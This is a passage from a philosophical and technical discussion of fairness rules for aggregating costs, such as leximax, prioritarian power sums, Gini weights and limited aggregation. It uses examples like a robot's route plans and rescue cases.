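Economists have a more exact argument for putting the worst-off first. It relies on a condition that the economist Peter Hammond introduced in the 1970s. Suppose plans c and d differ only in their costs to persons i and j, and that

dᵢ > cᵢ > cⱼ > dⱼ.

Person i is worse off than person j under both plans, c and d. If i is better off under c than under d, and j is better off under d than under c, Hammond equity requires that c rank at least as high as d.

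Hammond equity covers far more cases than the transfer principle, which applies only when one person loses exactly what the other gains. Under Hammond equity, the worse-off person i might gain one minute while person j loses eight, because the condition depends only on who is worse off, not by how much.

Consider two people whose delays are (10, 0) under one plan and (8, 7) under another. The second plan adds five minutes to the total, yet the following steps show that it must rank higher:

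1. Hammond equity ranks (9, 8) at least as high as (10, 0), because person 1 gains a minute and still waits longer than person 2.
2. Strong Pareto ranks (8, 7) above (9, 8), because both people gain.
3. So (8, 7) ranks above (10, 0).

Anonymity extends this to cases where the person with the longer delay differs between the two plans. Since (7, 8) ties with (8, 7), it also beats (10, 0), even though person 2 now has the longer delay. If the largest delays are equal, as in (10, 3) and (5, 10), we can use anonymity to replace (5, 10) with (10, 5), and (10, 3) is then better by strong Pareto. Steps like these settle every comparison between two-person plans, always in agreement with the leximax order.

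They also work for larger groups, one pair at a time. Start with the robot's plan A, (10, 0, 0, 0, 0), and take a little off person 1's delay at each step while giving one more person a four-minute wait:

(10, 0, 0, 0, 0) → (8, 4, 0, 0, 0) → (7, 4, 4, 0, 0) → (6, 4, 4, 4, 0) → (5, 4, 4, 4, 4)

Hammond equity implies that no step makes the plan worse. Plan B, (3, 3, 3, 3, 3), is better for everyone than the last plan in the chain, so strong Pareto ranks B above that plan and therefore above plan A. If a planner accepts Hammond equity only when everyone outside the pair has no delay, separability lets her apply it in the second step, where person 2 already waits four minutes.

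Hammond proved in 1976 that leximin, the benefit version of leximax, is the only ranking that satisfies his condition together with strong Pareto and anonymity. Hammond (1979) gives a broader result in *Equity in Two Person Situations*. Suppose social choice rests on comparing people's levels of welfare, people's welfare can take any pattern, and the choice between two options does not depend on other options. Then if social choice is equitable in some sense whenever only two people have a stake, it is equitable in that same sense in every case.

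The other properties cannot establish leximax without such a strong equity condition. Sakamoto (2020), in *Equity Principles and Interpersonal Comparison of Well-being*, reports that adding only a weaker condition, called minimal equity, still allows rules that follow the sum whenever two totals differ. A defender of the sum rule can therefore accept every premise of the argument except Hammond equity. She will say that (10, 0) is better than (9, 8), because saving one minute for the person who waits longer does not justify adding eight minutes to the other person's wait.

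The plain max rule satisfies Hammond equity and anonymity but violates strong Pareto and separability, so in practice it stops protecting other people once somebody's large cost is unavoidable. If one person must wait an hour whatever the robot does, the max rule treats all plans as equal as long as nobody else waits longer. Leximax still protects the others. Harsanyi notes that Rawls also favoured this version of the difference principle where a more specific rule is needed.

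### One death against five

Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others. As in the case of Al, Bob and Cait, the max rule ranks the two options equally, because somebody dies either way, while leximax favours saving the five.

Scanlon also wanted to save the larger group, and tried to explain why without combining people's claims. Like Kamm, he let a further person's claim break a tie. In the smallest case, A is on one rock and B and C are on another. A principle that still lets the rescuer save A when C is there allows her to decide exactly as she would have without C. C can object that this gives his life no weight.

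Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objects that C's claim tips the balance only together with B's. Henning endorses this objection against Kamm. It is especially awkward for Scanlon, because under contractualism we were supposed to consider people one by one.

Even if C's presence must make a difference, it need not guarantee his rescue. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, points out that a weighted lottery would also respond to C's presence, for instance by giving B and C a two-in-three chance of rescue. The tie-breaking argument also does not explain why the case for saving the larger group seems to grow stronger with the group's size, since each member has the same complaint whether the group contains two people or a billion.

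Leximax does not add claims either, but it does not fully escape Otsuka's objection. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, compares two ways of finding out which of two sets is larger. We can count the members of each, or we can pair them off and see which set has someone left over, which requires no numbers. Leximax works in the second way, cancelling A's death against B's so that C's death decides the matter. This should satisfy someone who objects to totals, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks we may look at only one claim from each side, since pairing off requires us to keep both B and C in view.

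Scanlon now accepts Otsuka's criticism and has given up comparing only the strongest complaint on each side. He calls that approach "strictly bilateral" and says it conflicts with contractualism's own demand to take everyone's reasons into account. He now argues that reasons can add up within one person's deliberation. For example, a father may have good reason to stay at work to write a paper, but his wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice. Their wishes together may give him enough reason to go home, even if neither would alone.

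In the same way, A must consider both B's and C's reasons before rejecting a principle that lets the rescuer save them. B's reason offsets A's, C's remains, and A's objection fails. If the rescuer instead proposes to save A, B may object, and because C's reason offsets A's, nothing opposes B's objection. The argument extends to larger groups, such as four people against three. Scanlon admits that it may look convoluted. It also creates an asymmetry, because other people's reasons can add up against an objection, while the objection itself must still belong to one person. Nobody's claim becomes stronger because others are on the same rock. But a rescuer who saves the smaller group wrongs each member of the larger one, so the number of people wronged grows with the larger group's size.

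Comparing complaints in pairs can also fail to produce a ranking at all. Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor with three pills. Each of the first three people would regain both arms from one pill and nothing more from a second. The fourth would regain one limb for each pill. The doctor has four options:

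| Who gets the pills | Limbs still paralysed, first three people | Fourth person | Sorted costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each of the first three | 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4, 2, 2, 2 | 10 |
| Two of the first three, and one for the fourth | 2, 2, 4 | 3 | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 11 |
| One of the first three, and two for the fourth | 2, 4, 4 | 2 | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 |
| All three for the fourth | 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 13 |

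Each move down the table takes two limbs from one person to give one limb to the fourth, so pairwise comparison ranks every option above the next. But when we compare the last option with the first, the fourth person stands to lose three limbs and nobody else more than two, so pairwise comparison ranks the last option above the first, and the ranking is circular. Otsuka uses the case against people who deny that numbers count, but adds that it also threatens Scanlon's original view.

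Leximax ranks the options without cycles, because each plan's sorted costs are the same whatever we compare it with. The sum rule gives the same order. The max rule ties all four options, since somebody has four paralysed limbs under each of them. Avoiding cycles is a strong reason for a planner who needs a consistent ranking to use leximax instead of Scanlon's original test, though it does not show that leximax gives the worst-off the right amount of priority.

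### A tiny relief at a million people's expense

Suppose that under one plan, one person bears a cost of 100 and a million others bear none. A second plan lowers that person's cost to 99 but raises everyone else's to 98. The max rule and leximax both rank the second plan higher, although it raises the total cost from 100 to more than 98 million.

A defender of leximax cannot dismiss this result as a quirk of very large numbers, because Hammond equity implies it through a series of changes that each affect only two people. Each change takes a millionth of a unit off the first person's cost and raises one other person's cost from 0 to 98. The first person is still the worse off of the two, so the change does not make the plan worse. A million such changes produce the second plan. Anyone who finds that plan unacceptable has to reject at least one of the changes, or accept that a series of changes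 can make a plan worse even if no single change does.

Harsanyi pressed this objection against Rawls with several examples. In one, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months even with the drug. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require giving the drug to the cancer patient, as the less fortunate of the two. This is a poor example against leximax, because one patient dies whichever choice the doctor makes. If we measure outcomes by the life each patient has left, the worst outcome is the same either way. Under leximin, the choice then depends on how long the survivor would live, so the drug goes to the patient who would gain decades rather than a few months.

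Another of Harsanyi's examples is more damaging. Society can use spare resources either to teach higher mathematics to an exceptionally gifted person who longs to learn it, or to give a person with a severe intellectual disability training that brings only minor satisfaction, such as learning to tie shoelaces. The second person is worse off either way, so the difference principle favours the training, even if providing it would deprive many people of higher education. He thinks common sense agrees with utilitarianism, since the resources would do much more good elsewhere.

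Rawls knew of such implications and defended them by appealing to Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi answers that refusing someone a resource they have no prior right to is not using them. He adds that if it were, denying many people something very important for one person's trivial gain would be an even clearer case of using people as means. This reply seems right as far as it goes, because a principle that forbids sacrificing people does not by itself determine whose loss counts as the sacrifice.

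Rawls also defended maximin by arguing that it applies to large-scale questions and not to doctors and patients. Harsanyi replies that his own examples are easy to enlarge. A government may have to choose between medical care for the hundreds of thousands who would benefit most and care for an equally large group of hopelessly ill patients. He asks at what number of people the moral principles are supposed to change. Rawls could answer that the kind of decision matters, not the number of people, because basic institutions shape whole lives. But that answer doesn't help someone defend maximin for planning a robot's route, which is the kind of decision Rawls set aside. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as an approximation in some cases, such as studying income tax, where it requires less detailed comparison of people's utilities than the utilitarian principle does.

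A contractualist can instead reject the max rule's verdict. Under the second plan, each of the million people can complain of a loss of 98, while the first person can complain of losing only 1 under the other plan. Compared one at a time, the million people's complaints are stronger. This reply defends contractualism against the example, but it leaves Scanlon's argument unable to support the max rule in the cases where the rule's priority to the worst-off is most extreme.

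Contractualists face more difficulty when each person in the larger group would lose only a little less than the single person would. Suppose we can save either one person from death or a million others from permanent paraplegia. No one would lose as much by becoming paraplegic as the first person would by dying, so if we compare complaints one at a time, we should save the one life. Zhang thinks we should prevent the paraplegias if there are enough of them. But anyone who agrees that many lesser harms can together match a death has to explain why enough headaches can't.

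Scanlon answered in 1998 that some harms are serious enough to be "relevant" to a greater one and others are not. When a life is at stake, the number of paraplegias may matter but the number of headaches does not. Philosophers such as Alex Voorhoeve have since developed rules from this idea. Zhang objects that Scanlon never explained what makes a harm relevant, or why a theory based on individual reasons may count relevant harms together. Any such explanation would justify saving the greater number directly, so the tie-breaking argument would be unnecessary. Zhang proposes that each individual may have personal reasons to want a rule that takes numbers into account. A theory can then justify its rules to each person separately, even though those rules require a rescuer to count.

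Scanlon conceded in 2002 that his treatment of aggregation was the part of his book "that seemed to me least satisfactory". As of his 2025 paper, he thinks it was a mistake to deal with cases like the transmitter room by ruling out all aggregation between people. He thinks many lesser reasons can sometimes counterbalance a weightier one, but he knows of no satisfactory general account of when they do.

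Scanlon still thinks that the station should free Jones immediately, but for a different reason. The company may owe its viewers an uninterrupted match, particularly if they have paid for it, but Jones's agony cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no such claims to add up. If the company were choosing a time for routine maintenance, the same fifteen minutes would count, and so would the number of people watching. Whether a cost is relevant therefore depends on its size, the decision being made and the relationship between the people involved. Scanlon accepts that this is broadly a moral question, and that it weakens his theory's power to explain right and wrong from individual reasons alone. A planner also has to work out which costs count against Jones before combining any, because a list of numbers does not show this.

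## The case for rules between the two

Suppose someone wants the television station to free Jones at once, but would not make a million people bear a cost of 98 each to spare one person a single unit. They cannot accept either the sum rule or the maximum rule as it stands. A planner can instead count every cost but give extra weight to the larger ones, or add costs as usual but leave out those that are trivial compared with what someone else stands to lose.

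### Giving priority to people with larger costs

Prioritarians hold that relieving a person's burden matters more the worse off that person is. Parfit, who set out the view in the 1990s, compared it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe than people lower down, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. Similarly, a prioritarian thinks a person's tenth minute of waiting is worse than their first because they have already waited nine minutes, however long anyone else waits.

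Giving priority to those in greatest need is different from reducing inequality. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, point out that a planner who measures only inequality may see no difference between evening out the fortunes of millionaires and moving the same sums to the very poor. They want a rule that gives some priority to those in greatest need, "but not at unlimited cost". Without such priority, repair crews can restore power to the most households after a disaster by starting with the cities, but rural customers may then face very long blackouts. Similarly, traffic lights that minimise total delay can hold up drivers on a side street for an impracticably long time.

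The simplest argument for priority compares two plans with the same total delay, such as (10, 0) and (5, 5) minutes for two people. The sum rule ranks them equally. Anyone who prefers the even split already gives longer delays some extra weight and only has to decide how much. A defender of the sum rule can reply that minutes are a poor measure of how bad a delay is, because the tenth minute may be worse than the first. Prioritarians accept that correction, but after working out how bad each delay is for the person delayed, they give the worse ones further weight.

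This further weight creates a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a guaranteed delay of six minutes is worse for someone than an even chance of ten minutes or none. A planner who squares the delays prefers the guaranteed delay, because 36 is less than half of 100, even though it is worse for the only person affected. Prioritarians must therefore either give up Harsanyi's Pareto premise for prospects or apply their weights to each person's expected cost.

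### Power sums

A planner can put priority into numbers by raising each cost to a power before adding:

c₁ᵖ + … + cₙᵖ, with p ≥ 1.

With p = 1 this is the sum rule. Larger powers give the robot's plans these scores, where lower is better:

| Power p | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A 10, D 11, C 12, B 15 |
| 1.2 | D 14.4, C 14.9, A 15.8, B 18.7 |
| 2 | C 36, D 43, B 45, A 100 |
| 3 | C 108, B 135, D 179, A 1,000 |

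A ranks first until p reaches about 1.10. D then leads until about 1.36, and C leads after that. B never ranks first, because C beats it at every p. B does overtake A once p exceeds ln 5 ÷ ln(10/3), or about 1.34, because 5 × 3ᵖ is then smaller than 10ᵖ and five three-minute delays count for less than one ten-minute delay. B also passes D at about 2.15, and from then on the order is the same as under leximax.

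Whenever leximax ranks one plan above another, a large enough p gives the same ranking, but how large p must be depends on the plans. With five people and whole-minute delays of up to ten minutes, any p of 16 or more reproduces leximax exactly, since one ten-minute delay then outweighs five nine-minute delays. In the case of the million people, p would have to exceed about 684 before the planner put the burden on them. A planner who uses squares also violates Hammond equity by preferring (10, 0), which scores 100, to (9, 8), which scores 145.

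The power p determines how fast priority grows as a delay gets longer. At p = 2, a little more waiting counts twice as much for someone with a ten-minute delay as for someone with a five-minute delay. At p = 3, it counts four times as much. The first moments of a delay count for almost nothing. At p = 2, ten minutes of delay scores 100 if one person bears it all, but 0.17 if it is split into one-second delays for 600 people.

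α-fairness is a similar family of formulas for benefits. Its score is the sum of uᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α), where uᵢ is person i's benefit. When α = 1, the score is instead the sum of log uᵢ, which gives plans the same ranking as the product of the benefits (the Nash product). The formula is the sum rule at α = 0 and approaches maximin as α grows. Chen and Hooker explain α as a rate of exchange. If person j has more than person i, a small gain for i makes up for a loss to j that is (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α times as large. With α = 2, someone who has three times as much can lose about nine units for each unit the other person gains.

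### Weights that depend on rank

Priority can also depend on where a person's cost comes in the sorted list. The generalised Gini rule multiplies the sorted costs by weights that fall from the largest cost to the smallest:

w₁c↓₁ + … + wₙc↓ₙ, with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ > 0.

Weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 give C a score of 42, B 45, D 46 and A 50.

The name comes from the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality by the gaps between every pair of people. Chen and Hooker describe a rule by Eisenhandler and Tzur that adds up these gaps, divides by the number of people and subtracts the result from the total benefit. For costs, the planner adds the result to the total instead, because gaps make a plan worse. Plan A has four gaps of ten minutes, so its score is 10 + 40/5 = 18. The other scores are 16.2 for D, 15 for B and 14.4 for C. Weights of 1.8, 1.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 on the sorted delays give the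 same scores, so this rule is one form of the generalised Gini rule.

In another special case, the planner minimises the total delay plus μ times the largest delay, so the largest delay has a weight of 1 + μ and all the others have a weight of 1. The robot follows plan A when μ is below 0.2, plan D when it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and plan C when it is above 0.5. Only the largest delay gets extra weight, so (10,4,0,0,0) and (10,2,2,0,0) tie however large μ is. As μ grows, the rule approaches the max rule with ties broken by the total, which differs from leximax.

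A planner who wants to approximate leximax with rank weights needs weights that fall steeply, like the 10,000, 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 that worked for the robot. Chen and Hooker warn that such large differences can make the calculations numerically unstable. The software also has to work out which person gets which weight while it chooses the plan.

### Switching between criteria at a chosen gap

Hooker and Williams proposed a different compromise in 2012. The planner chooses a gap, Δ, measured in the same units as the costs. If two people's delays differ by Δ or more, she judges a plan by its total delay. If they are closer than that, she judges it by the longer delay. In the version for any number of people, restated here for costs, each person counts as bearing either their own cost plus Δ or the plan's largest cost, M, whichever is smaller. The planner minimises

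min(c₁ + Δ, M) + … + min(cₙ + Δ, M).

Anyone whose cost is within Δ of the largest therefore counts as if they were as badly off as the worst-off person. These are the scores for the robot's plans:

| Gap Δ (minutes) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 1 | 14 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 21 |
| 10 | 50 | 15 | 15 | 25 |

The Hooker-Williams rule ranges from the sum to the maximum, but it is not a form of prioritarianism. Suppose a planner can take one minute off the longer of two delays by adding three minutes to the shorter one. If she minimizes the sum of squared delays, she refuses to change (10, 6) to (9, 9), because that raises the score from 136 to 162, but she changes (10, 0) to (9, 3), because that lowers it from 100 to 90. Under the Hooker-Williams rule with a gap of five minutes, she accepts the first trade, which lowers the score from 20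 to 18, and refuses the second, which raises it from 15 to 17.

The rule works this way because it limits how much others must give up. Chen and Hooker give the example of two patients, one of whom can improve beyond a certain point only if the other makes an extraordinary sacrifice. It may then be reasonable to stop favouring the sicker patient and look at the total. The limit is harder to defend when one person is far worse off simply because they have had all the bad luck, and they would be easy to help.

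If Δ is three minutes or more, the rule also scores B and C equally, so the planner again has no reason to spare person 5 a pointless wait. With three people, the rule can violate the transfer principle. When Δ is five minutes, moving a minute of delay from the second person to the third changes (10, 6, 0) to (10, 5, 1) and raises the score from 25 to 26. The rule counts the second person as waiting ten minutes in both cases, so shortening their wait doesn't lower the score, while the third person's extra minute adds one. Chen and Hooker show that the rule satisfies the transfer principle only for two people, contrary to an earlier survey.

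They propose replacing the single score with a series of scores. The planner uses the Hooker-Williams score to fix the worst-off person's position, then uses a new score to fix the second worst-off person's, and continues until the next person is no longer within Δ of the worst-off. This breaks the tie between B and C in favour of C. On realistically sized problems in healthcare and disaster shelter planning, the calculation took between a fraction of a second and 18 seconds for each value of Δ. The new scores can still violate the transfer principle, but they satisfy a weaker version in which everyone above one level gives equally and everyone below another level receives equally.

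### What choosing a formula decides

The four formulas differ in the properties they keep:

| Rule | Separability | Strong Pareto | Strict transfer principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power sum, p above 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generalised Gini, strictly falling weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sum plus a multiple of the maximum | No | Yes | No |
| Hooker-Williams, Δ above 0 | No | No | No |

The power sum alone keeps separability, because each person's contribution depends only on their own cost. With rank weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, plan B narrowly beats plan D, 45 to 46. Persons 2 and 5 wait three minutes under both plans. If they waited nine minutes under both instead, D would win, 96 to 99, even though nothing would have changed for the people whose waits depend on the choice. The sum plus the maximum (μ = 1) also lacks separability. It ranks D above A, but if person 3 had to wait ten minutes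 under both plans, it would rank A above D.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the planner gives extra weight to larger costs. Parfit's comparison with altitude supports a separable rule, because how badly off someone is does not depend on how others fare. Someone who objects to the gaps between people should expect other people's costs to matter, and can accept rank weights.

The power sum has a different weakness. It satisfies Pareto, anonymity and separability, so it must break some other condition of the theorem of Deschamps and Gevers, and it does so because its ranking depends on where the planner starts counting. If all five people have already waited ten minutes before the robot arrives, the squares of their full waits add up to 763 for D, 776 for C, 800 for A and 845 for B, so D replaces C in first place. Rank weights would leave the order unchanged. A planner who uses powers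 therefore has to decide whether to give priority to people with long delays on this crossing or to people who have waited longest overall.

Choosing p is also a moral decision. A power of 1.05 selects plan A, 1.2 selects plan D and 2 selects plan C, so the choice determines whether person 1 waits ten, five or three minutes. Chen and Hooker complain that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, and they find the weights on the sum and the minimum just as hard to interpret. They prefer Δ because it has the same units as the costs and shows who counts as disadvantaged. This makes Δ easier to discuss, but it does not show which value is right.

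A planner could choose p by asking how many five-minute delays are as bad as one ten-minute delay. If the answer is two, p is 1. If it is four, p is 2, and if it is ten, p is about 3.3. But a power that seems right for short delays may give unacceptable answers in other cases. If Jones's extra pain counts as 10,000 units and each viewer's loss as one, then when p is 2, the losses of more than 100 million viewers outweigh his pain. A larger p only raises the number of viewers needed.

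### Adding only the claims that are strong enough

Someone who thinks no audience could be large enough to outweigh the harm to Jones needs a rule that does not always add harms together. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defends a version of Scanlon's idea that lesser harms should be added up against a greater one only if they are serious enough to be relevant to it.

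His principle is called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, sets out its five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if the rescuer cannot satisfy them together.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
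5. The rescuer should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting each by its strength.

Suppose a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, a claim to avoid being permanently bedridden 40, and a claim to avoid a very minor harm 0.01. A claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. When one life competes with a thousand people who would be bedridden, their claims are relevant and add up to 40,000, so the rescuer saves the thousand. When one life competes with a billion minor harms, the harms would outweigh the life in a simple sum, by ten million to 100. But each minor claim is far below the required strength of 10, so none is relevant and the rescuer saves the life. If all three groups need help, the minor claims are still irrelevant, and the rescuer saves the thousand.

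This gives relevance an exact place in the procedure, but it doesn't explain why weak claims should drop out. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, develops Voorhoeve's answer using two people, Xavier and Yolanda. If Yolanda could either avoid a headache or save Xavier's life, she would have a duty to save him. She therefore cannot complain when someone else saves him and leaves her with the headache, and neither can anyone else with a headache. But she would not have a duty to give up her legs to save Xavier's life, so a claim to keep one's legs does count against his. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, offers a related test, on which we should count a person's claim only if we could sympathise with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim.

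These tests partly answer Zhang's complaint that Scanlon never explained relevance. They still depend on the assumption that we may test each person's claim separately before adding any of them, which a defender of the sum rule disputes.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* objects to the compromise from the other side. It asks how much it matters if a googol people (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) each wait a few extra minutes for a show to start. If the delay matters enormously, our intuitions about large numbers are unreliable, including the intuition that we should delay the show to help a stagehand who collapses. If it matters little even when nobody's life is at stake, then people's losses do not seem to add up. A defender of relevance could answer that the importance of the delay depends on the alternatives, but the paper calls this baffling, since we can apparently judge how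 bad a delay is without knowing the alternatives. A planner who accepts the defender's answer can choose from a given set of plans, but she cannot give each plan a fixed score.

### Cycles and third options

Very minor harms cause no difficulty in the example above because they are too weak to count against either of the other harms. A problem arises when each harm is relevant to the next most severe harm but not to the one above that. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, considers a rescuer who can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury or a million people from headaches. Headaches are relevant to serious injuries, and serious injuries to death, but headaches are not relevant to death. A hundred serious injuries outweigh one death, and a thousand headaches outweigh one serious injury. If the rescuer compares the options in pairs, she should prevent the injuries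 rather than the death, the headaches rather than the injuries, and the death rather than the headaches.

The robot's plans can also form a cycle. Suppose the strength of a person's claim is the number of minutes one plan would save them compared with the other, and a claim is relevant if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Claims for the first plan | Claims for the second plan | Winner |
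|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | 3 + 3 (persons 2 and 5) | 5 (person 1) | A |
| D or C | 3 + 3 (persons 3 and 4) | 2 + 3 (persons 1 and 5) | D |
| C or A | 7 (person 1) | 3 + 3 + 3, all irrelevant (persons 2, 3 and 4) | C |

Planning software often keeps the best plan found so far and compares it with the next candidate. Among A, C and D, it would end with whichever plan it checked last, because A beats D, C beats A, and D beats C. The robot's route and the length of person 1's delay would therefore depend on the order in which the software checked the plans.

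Tomlin thinks defenders of relevance have a convincing reply to the charge of inconsistency. Their principle concerns what we ought to choose, and even a utilitarian may choose in a cycle. Suppose onlookers would be happiest if A won a prize, less happy if B won and least happy if C won, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. A utilitarian may then choose A over B, B over C and C over A. We can break this cycle by treating "A wins and C is miserable" as a different outcome from "A wins". Defenders of relevance can likewise say that curing headaches while someone dies is a different act from curing headaches when nobody is dying. Cycles are more damaging to a view such as Larry Temkin's, on which relevance determines which outcomes are better, since most people expect "better than" not to form cycles.

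Voorhoeve's principle can still select one of the three options if it tests each claim against the strongest competing claim in the whole set. The headaches then don't count because someone's life is at stake, and the rescuer prevents the 100 serious injuries. But if the dying person can no longer be saved, the headaches count again and outweigh the injuries. The choice between preventing injuries and curing headaches therefore depends on whether the rescuer could save the dying person, even though the rescuer would not have chosen to do so. Privitera (2017) argues in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* that Voorhoeve has not solved the problems that this cyclic pattern creates.

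Mann accepts the reply about different acts but rejects Voorhoeve's method for another reason. Suppose the rescuer can save one person from death, save 1,000 people from serious injury, or save 999 people from serious injury and a million from headaches. The last option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. But under Voorhoeve's method, the headaches don't count because a life is at stake, so the rescuer prevents the 1,000 injuries. Mann thinks respect for the dying person requires only that headaches not count against saving that person, so they may still help decide between the other two options. She would therefore test relevance separately for each pair of options and choose one that no other option defeats, if there is one. In a cycle, each option loses to another, so the rescuer needs to know more about the options than which one wins each comparison.

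Voorhoeve's method also needs a single fixed claim for each person. Mann shows that this is hard to define when a person could end up at more than two levels of well-being. For instance, person 1's delay could be ten, five or three minutes, and it is unclear whether plan C satisfies a claim to save seven minutes or only two.

Measuring each person's claim from the worst possible result can give absurd answers. Suppose a rescuer can cure a million headaches or save one life, and we add a third option under which all these people die. Each person with a headache now has a very strong claim, because they would otherwise die, so the rescuer would have to cure the headaches. Measuring only from the next-worst result fails too. If the rescuer could bring the dying person to any of a hundred levels of health, the claim to life would be split into a hundred small claims, each no stronger than the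 claim to have a headache cured, and the rescuer would again have to cure the headaches.

A planner who wants a complete ranking could instead draw a fixed line between serious and minor costs. Mann notes that a view with separate classes of claims, in which no number of lower claims outweighs a higher one, might avoid cycles. Suppose the robot's planner treats delays of four minutes or more as serious, first minimises their total, and then breaks ties with the total of the minor delays. She ranks the plans C, B, D, A, whatever other plans are available. But one delay of exactly four minutes outweighs any number of delays a second shorter. The line can also violate the transfer principle. Moving a minute from the first person to the second turns (10, 3.5) into (9, 4.5), which this planner must count as worse because it creates a second serious delay.

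### Adding people to both sides

Even a choice between two groups can go wrong when the people within a group have different claims. Tomlin imagines one dying person in group A and ten people facing severe impairment in group B. Suppose the dying person's claim has a strength of 95, each of the ten has a claim of 10, and a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Group B wins by 100 to 95. Now suppose ten people facing mild impairment join each group, with claims of 1.1 each. Those in group A compete with claims of 10, so their claims count and raise the group's total to 106. Those in group B compete with the dying person's claim of 95, so their claims don't count and the total stays at 100. Group A now wins, although both groups gained identical claims.

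Comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side would avoid this reversal but create another. Ten people facing mild impairment would outweigh one person facing severe impairment by 11 to 10, but adding one dying person to each group would make the mild impairments irrelevant and reverse the decision. Tomlin concludes that neither way of measuring relevance is attractive.

Joe Horton turned this problem into a general argument in *Always Aggregate* (2018), where he concluded that we should aggregate fully. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, restates the argument with four harms: death, paraplegia, the loss of a limb and the loss of a finger. Two claims at one level match one claim at the level above, and a claim is relevant to claims up to two levels above it. Five limbs therefore outweigh one life, and a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia.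 Now suppose we have to choose between these combined groups:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | |
| Paraplegia | 100 | |
| Loss of a limb | | 5 |
| Loss of a finger | | 1,000 |

If we save group 2, our decisions respond perversely to extra people. One life takes priority over a thousand fingers, because fingers are irrelevant to a life. But the life's side would then lose that priority if we added a hundred cases of paraplegia to it and only five limbs to the other side. If we save group 1, we favour the life and the paraplegia together, even though, taken separately, the limbs take priority over the life and the fingers take priority over the paraplegia.

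Hart agrees that saving group 2 would be terrible, but he accepts saving group 1. He points out that we can also compare the life with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, in which case group 1 wins both comparisons. Whatever a defender of relevance decides about the combined groups, some way of dividing them will produce the opposite result, so they have to give up the principle that a group that wins each separate comparison also wins overall.

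Hart argues that this is acceptable because combinations often have different value from their parts. A bookend is worth more with its pair, and a football team can win even if each of its players is weaker than their opponent. In the combined case, we can match claims of similar strength. The hundred cases of paraplegia cancel the five lost limbs. No relevant claim is then left to oppose the life, and the fingers are not counted. This explains the decision to save group 1, and he argues that his method also avoids the perverse response to extra people. But the method only compares two groups, so a planner choosing among many plans would still need a way to avoid cycles.

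Horton anticipated the defence of saving group 1 and attacked it with a case involving two pairs of buttons. One pair lets you choose between saving the life and saving the limbs, and the other between preventing the paraplegia and saving the fingers. If your arms are too short to reach both pairs at once, you should apparently make two separate decisions and save the limbs and the fingers. If they are slightly longer, you may press one button from each pair together and save the life and the people facing paraplegia. Hart replies that the timing doesn't matter. The decisions are separate if you can combine them freely, and form a single decision if choosing the limbs also commits you to choosing the fingers.

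### Repeated decisions

Hart's reply still allows separate decisions to add up to a result that the rescuer would have rejected as a package. Horton (2020) built a second argument on this in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*. We may expose one person to a tiny risk of death to cure another's headache, as people do when they drive to get someone aspirin. But if a rescuer does this often enough, with the risks arranged as tickets in a single lottery, someone is certain to die so that others can avoid headaches.

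Wu, in *Aggregation and Reductio*, shows that the problem arises without any risk. Suppose 20 arms outweigh one life and 20 fingers outweigh one arm, but no number of fingers outweighs a life. A rescuer faces three choices, each affecting different people:

| Day | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives or 40 arms | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms or 1,600 fingers | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers or 1 life | 1 life |

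The rescuer saves one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. Making the opposite choice every day would have saved twice as many of each.

Wu defends relevance by separating two ways of thinking about the week. A rescuer with an immediate perspective considers only the people today's choice affects, and so makes the three choices in the table. A rescuer with a planning perspective compares whole sequences of choices and makes the opposite ones. The argument against relevance succeeds only if both perspectives apply at once, and Wu thinks there are independent reasons to doubt that they do.

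For example, someone may have no preference between coffee and tea, even if one of them comes with a dollar. They may then reasonably choose tea over coffee with a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea with a dollar on Tuesday. The opposite choices would have given them the same drinks and two dollars more. If this is possible, choices that are each sensible can add up to a poor sequence even when nobody is weighing one person's claims against another's.

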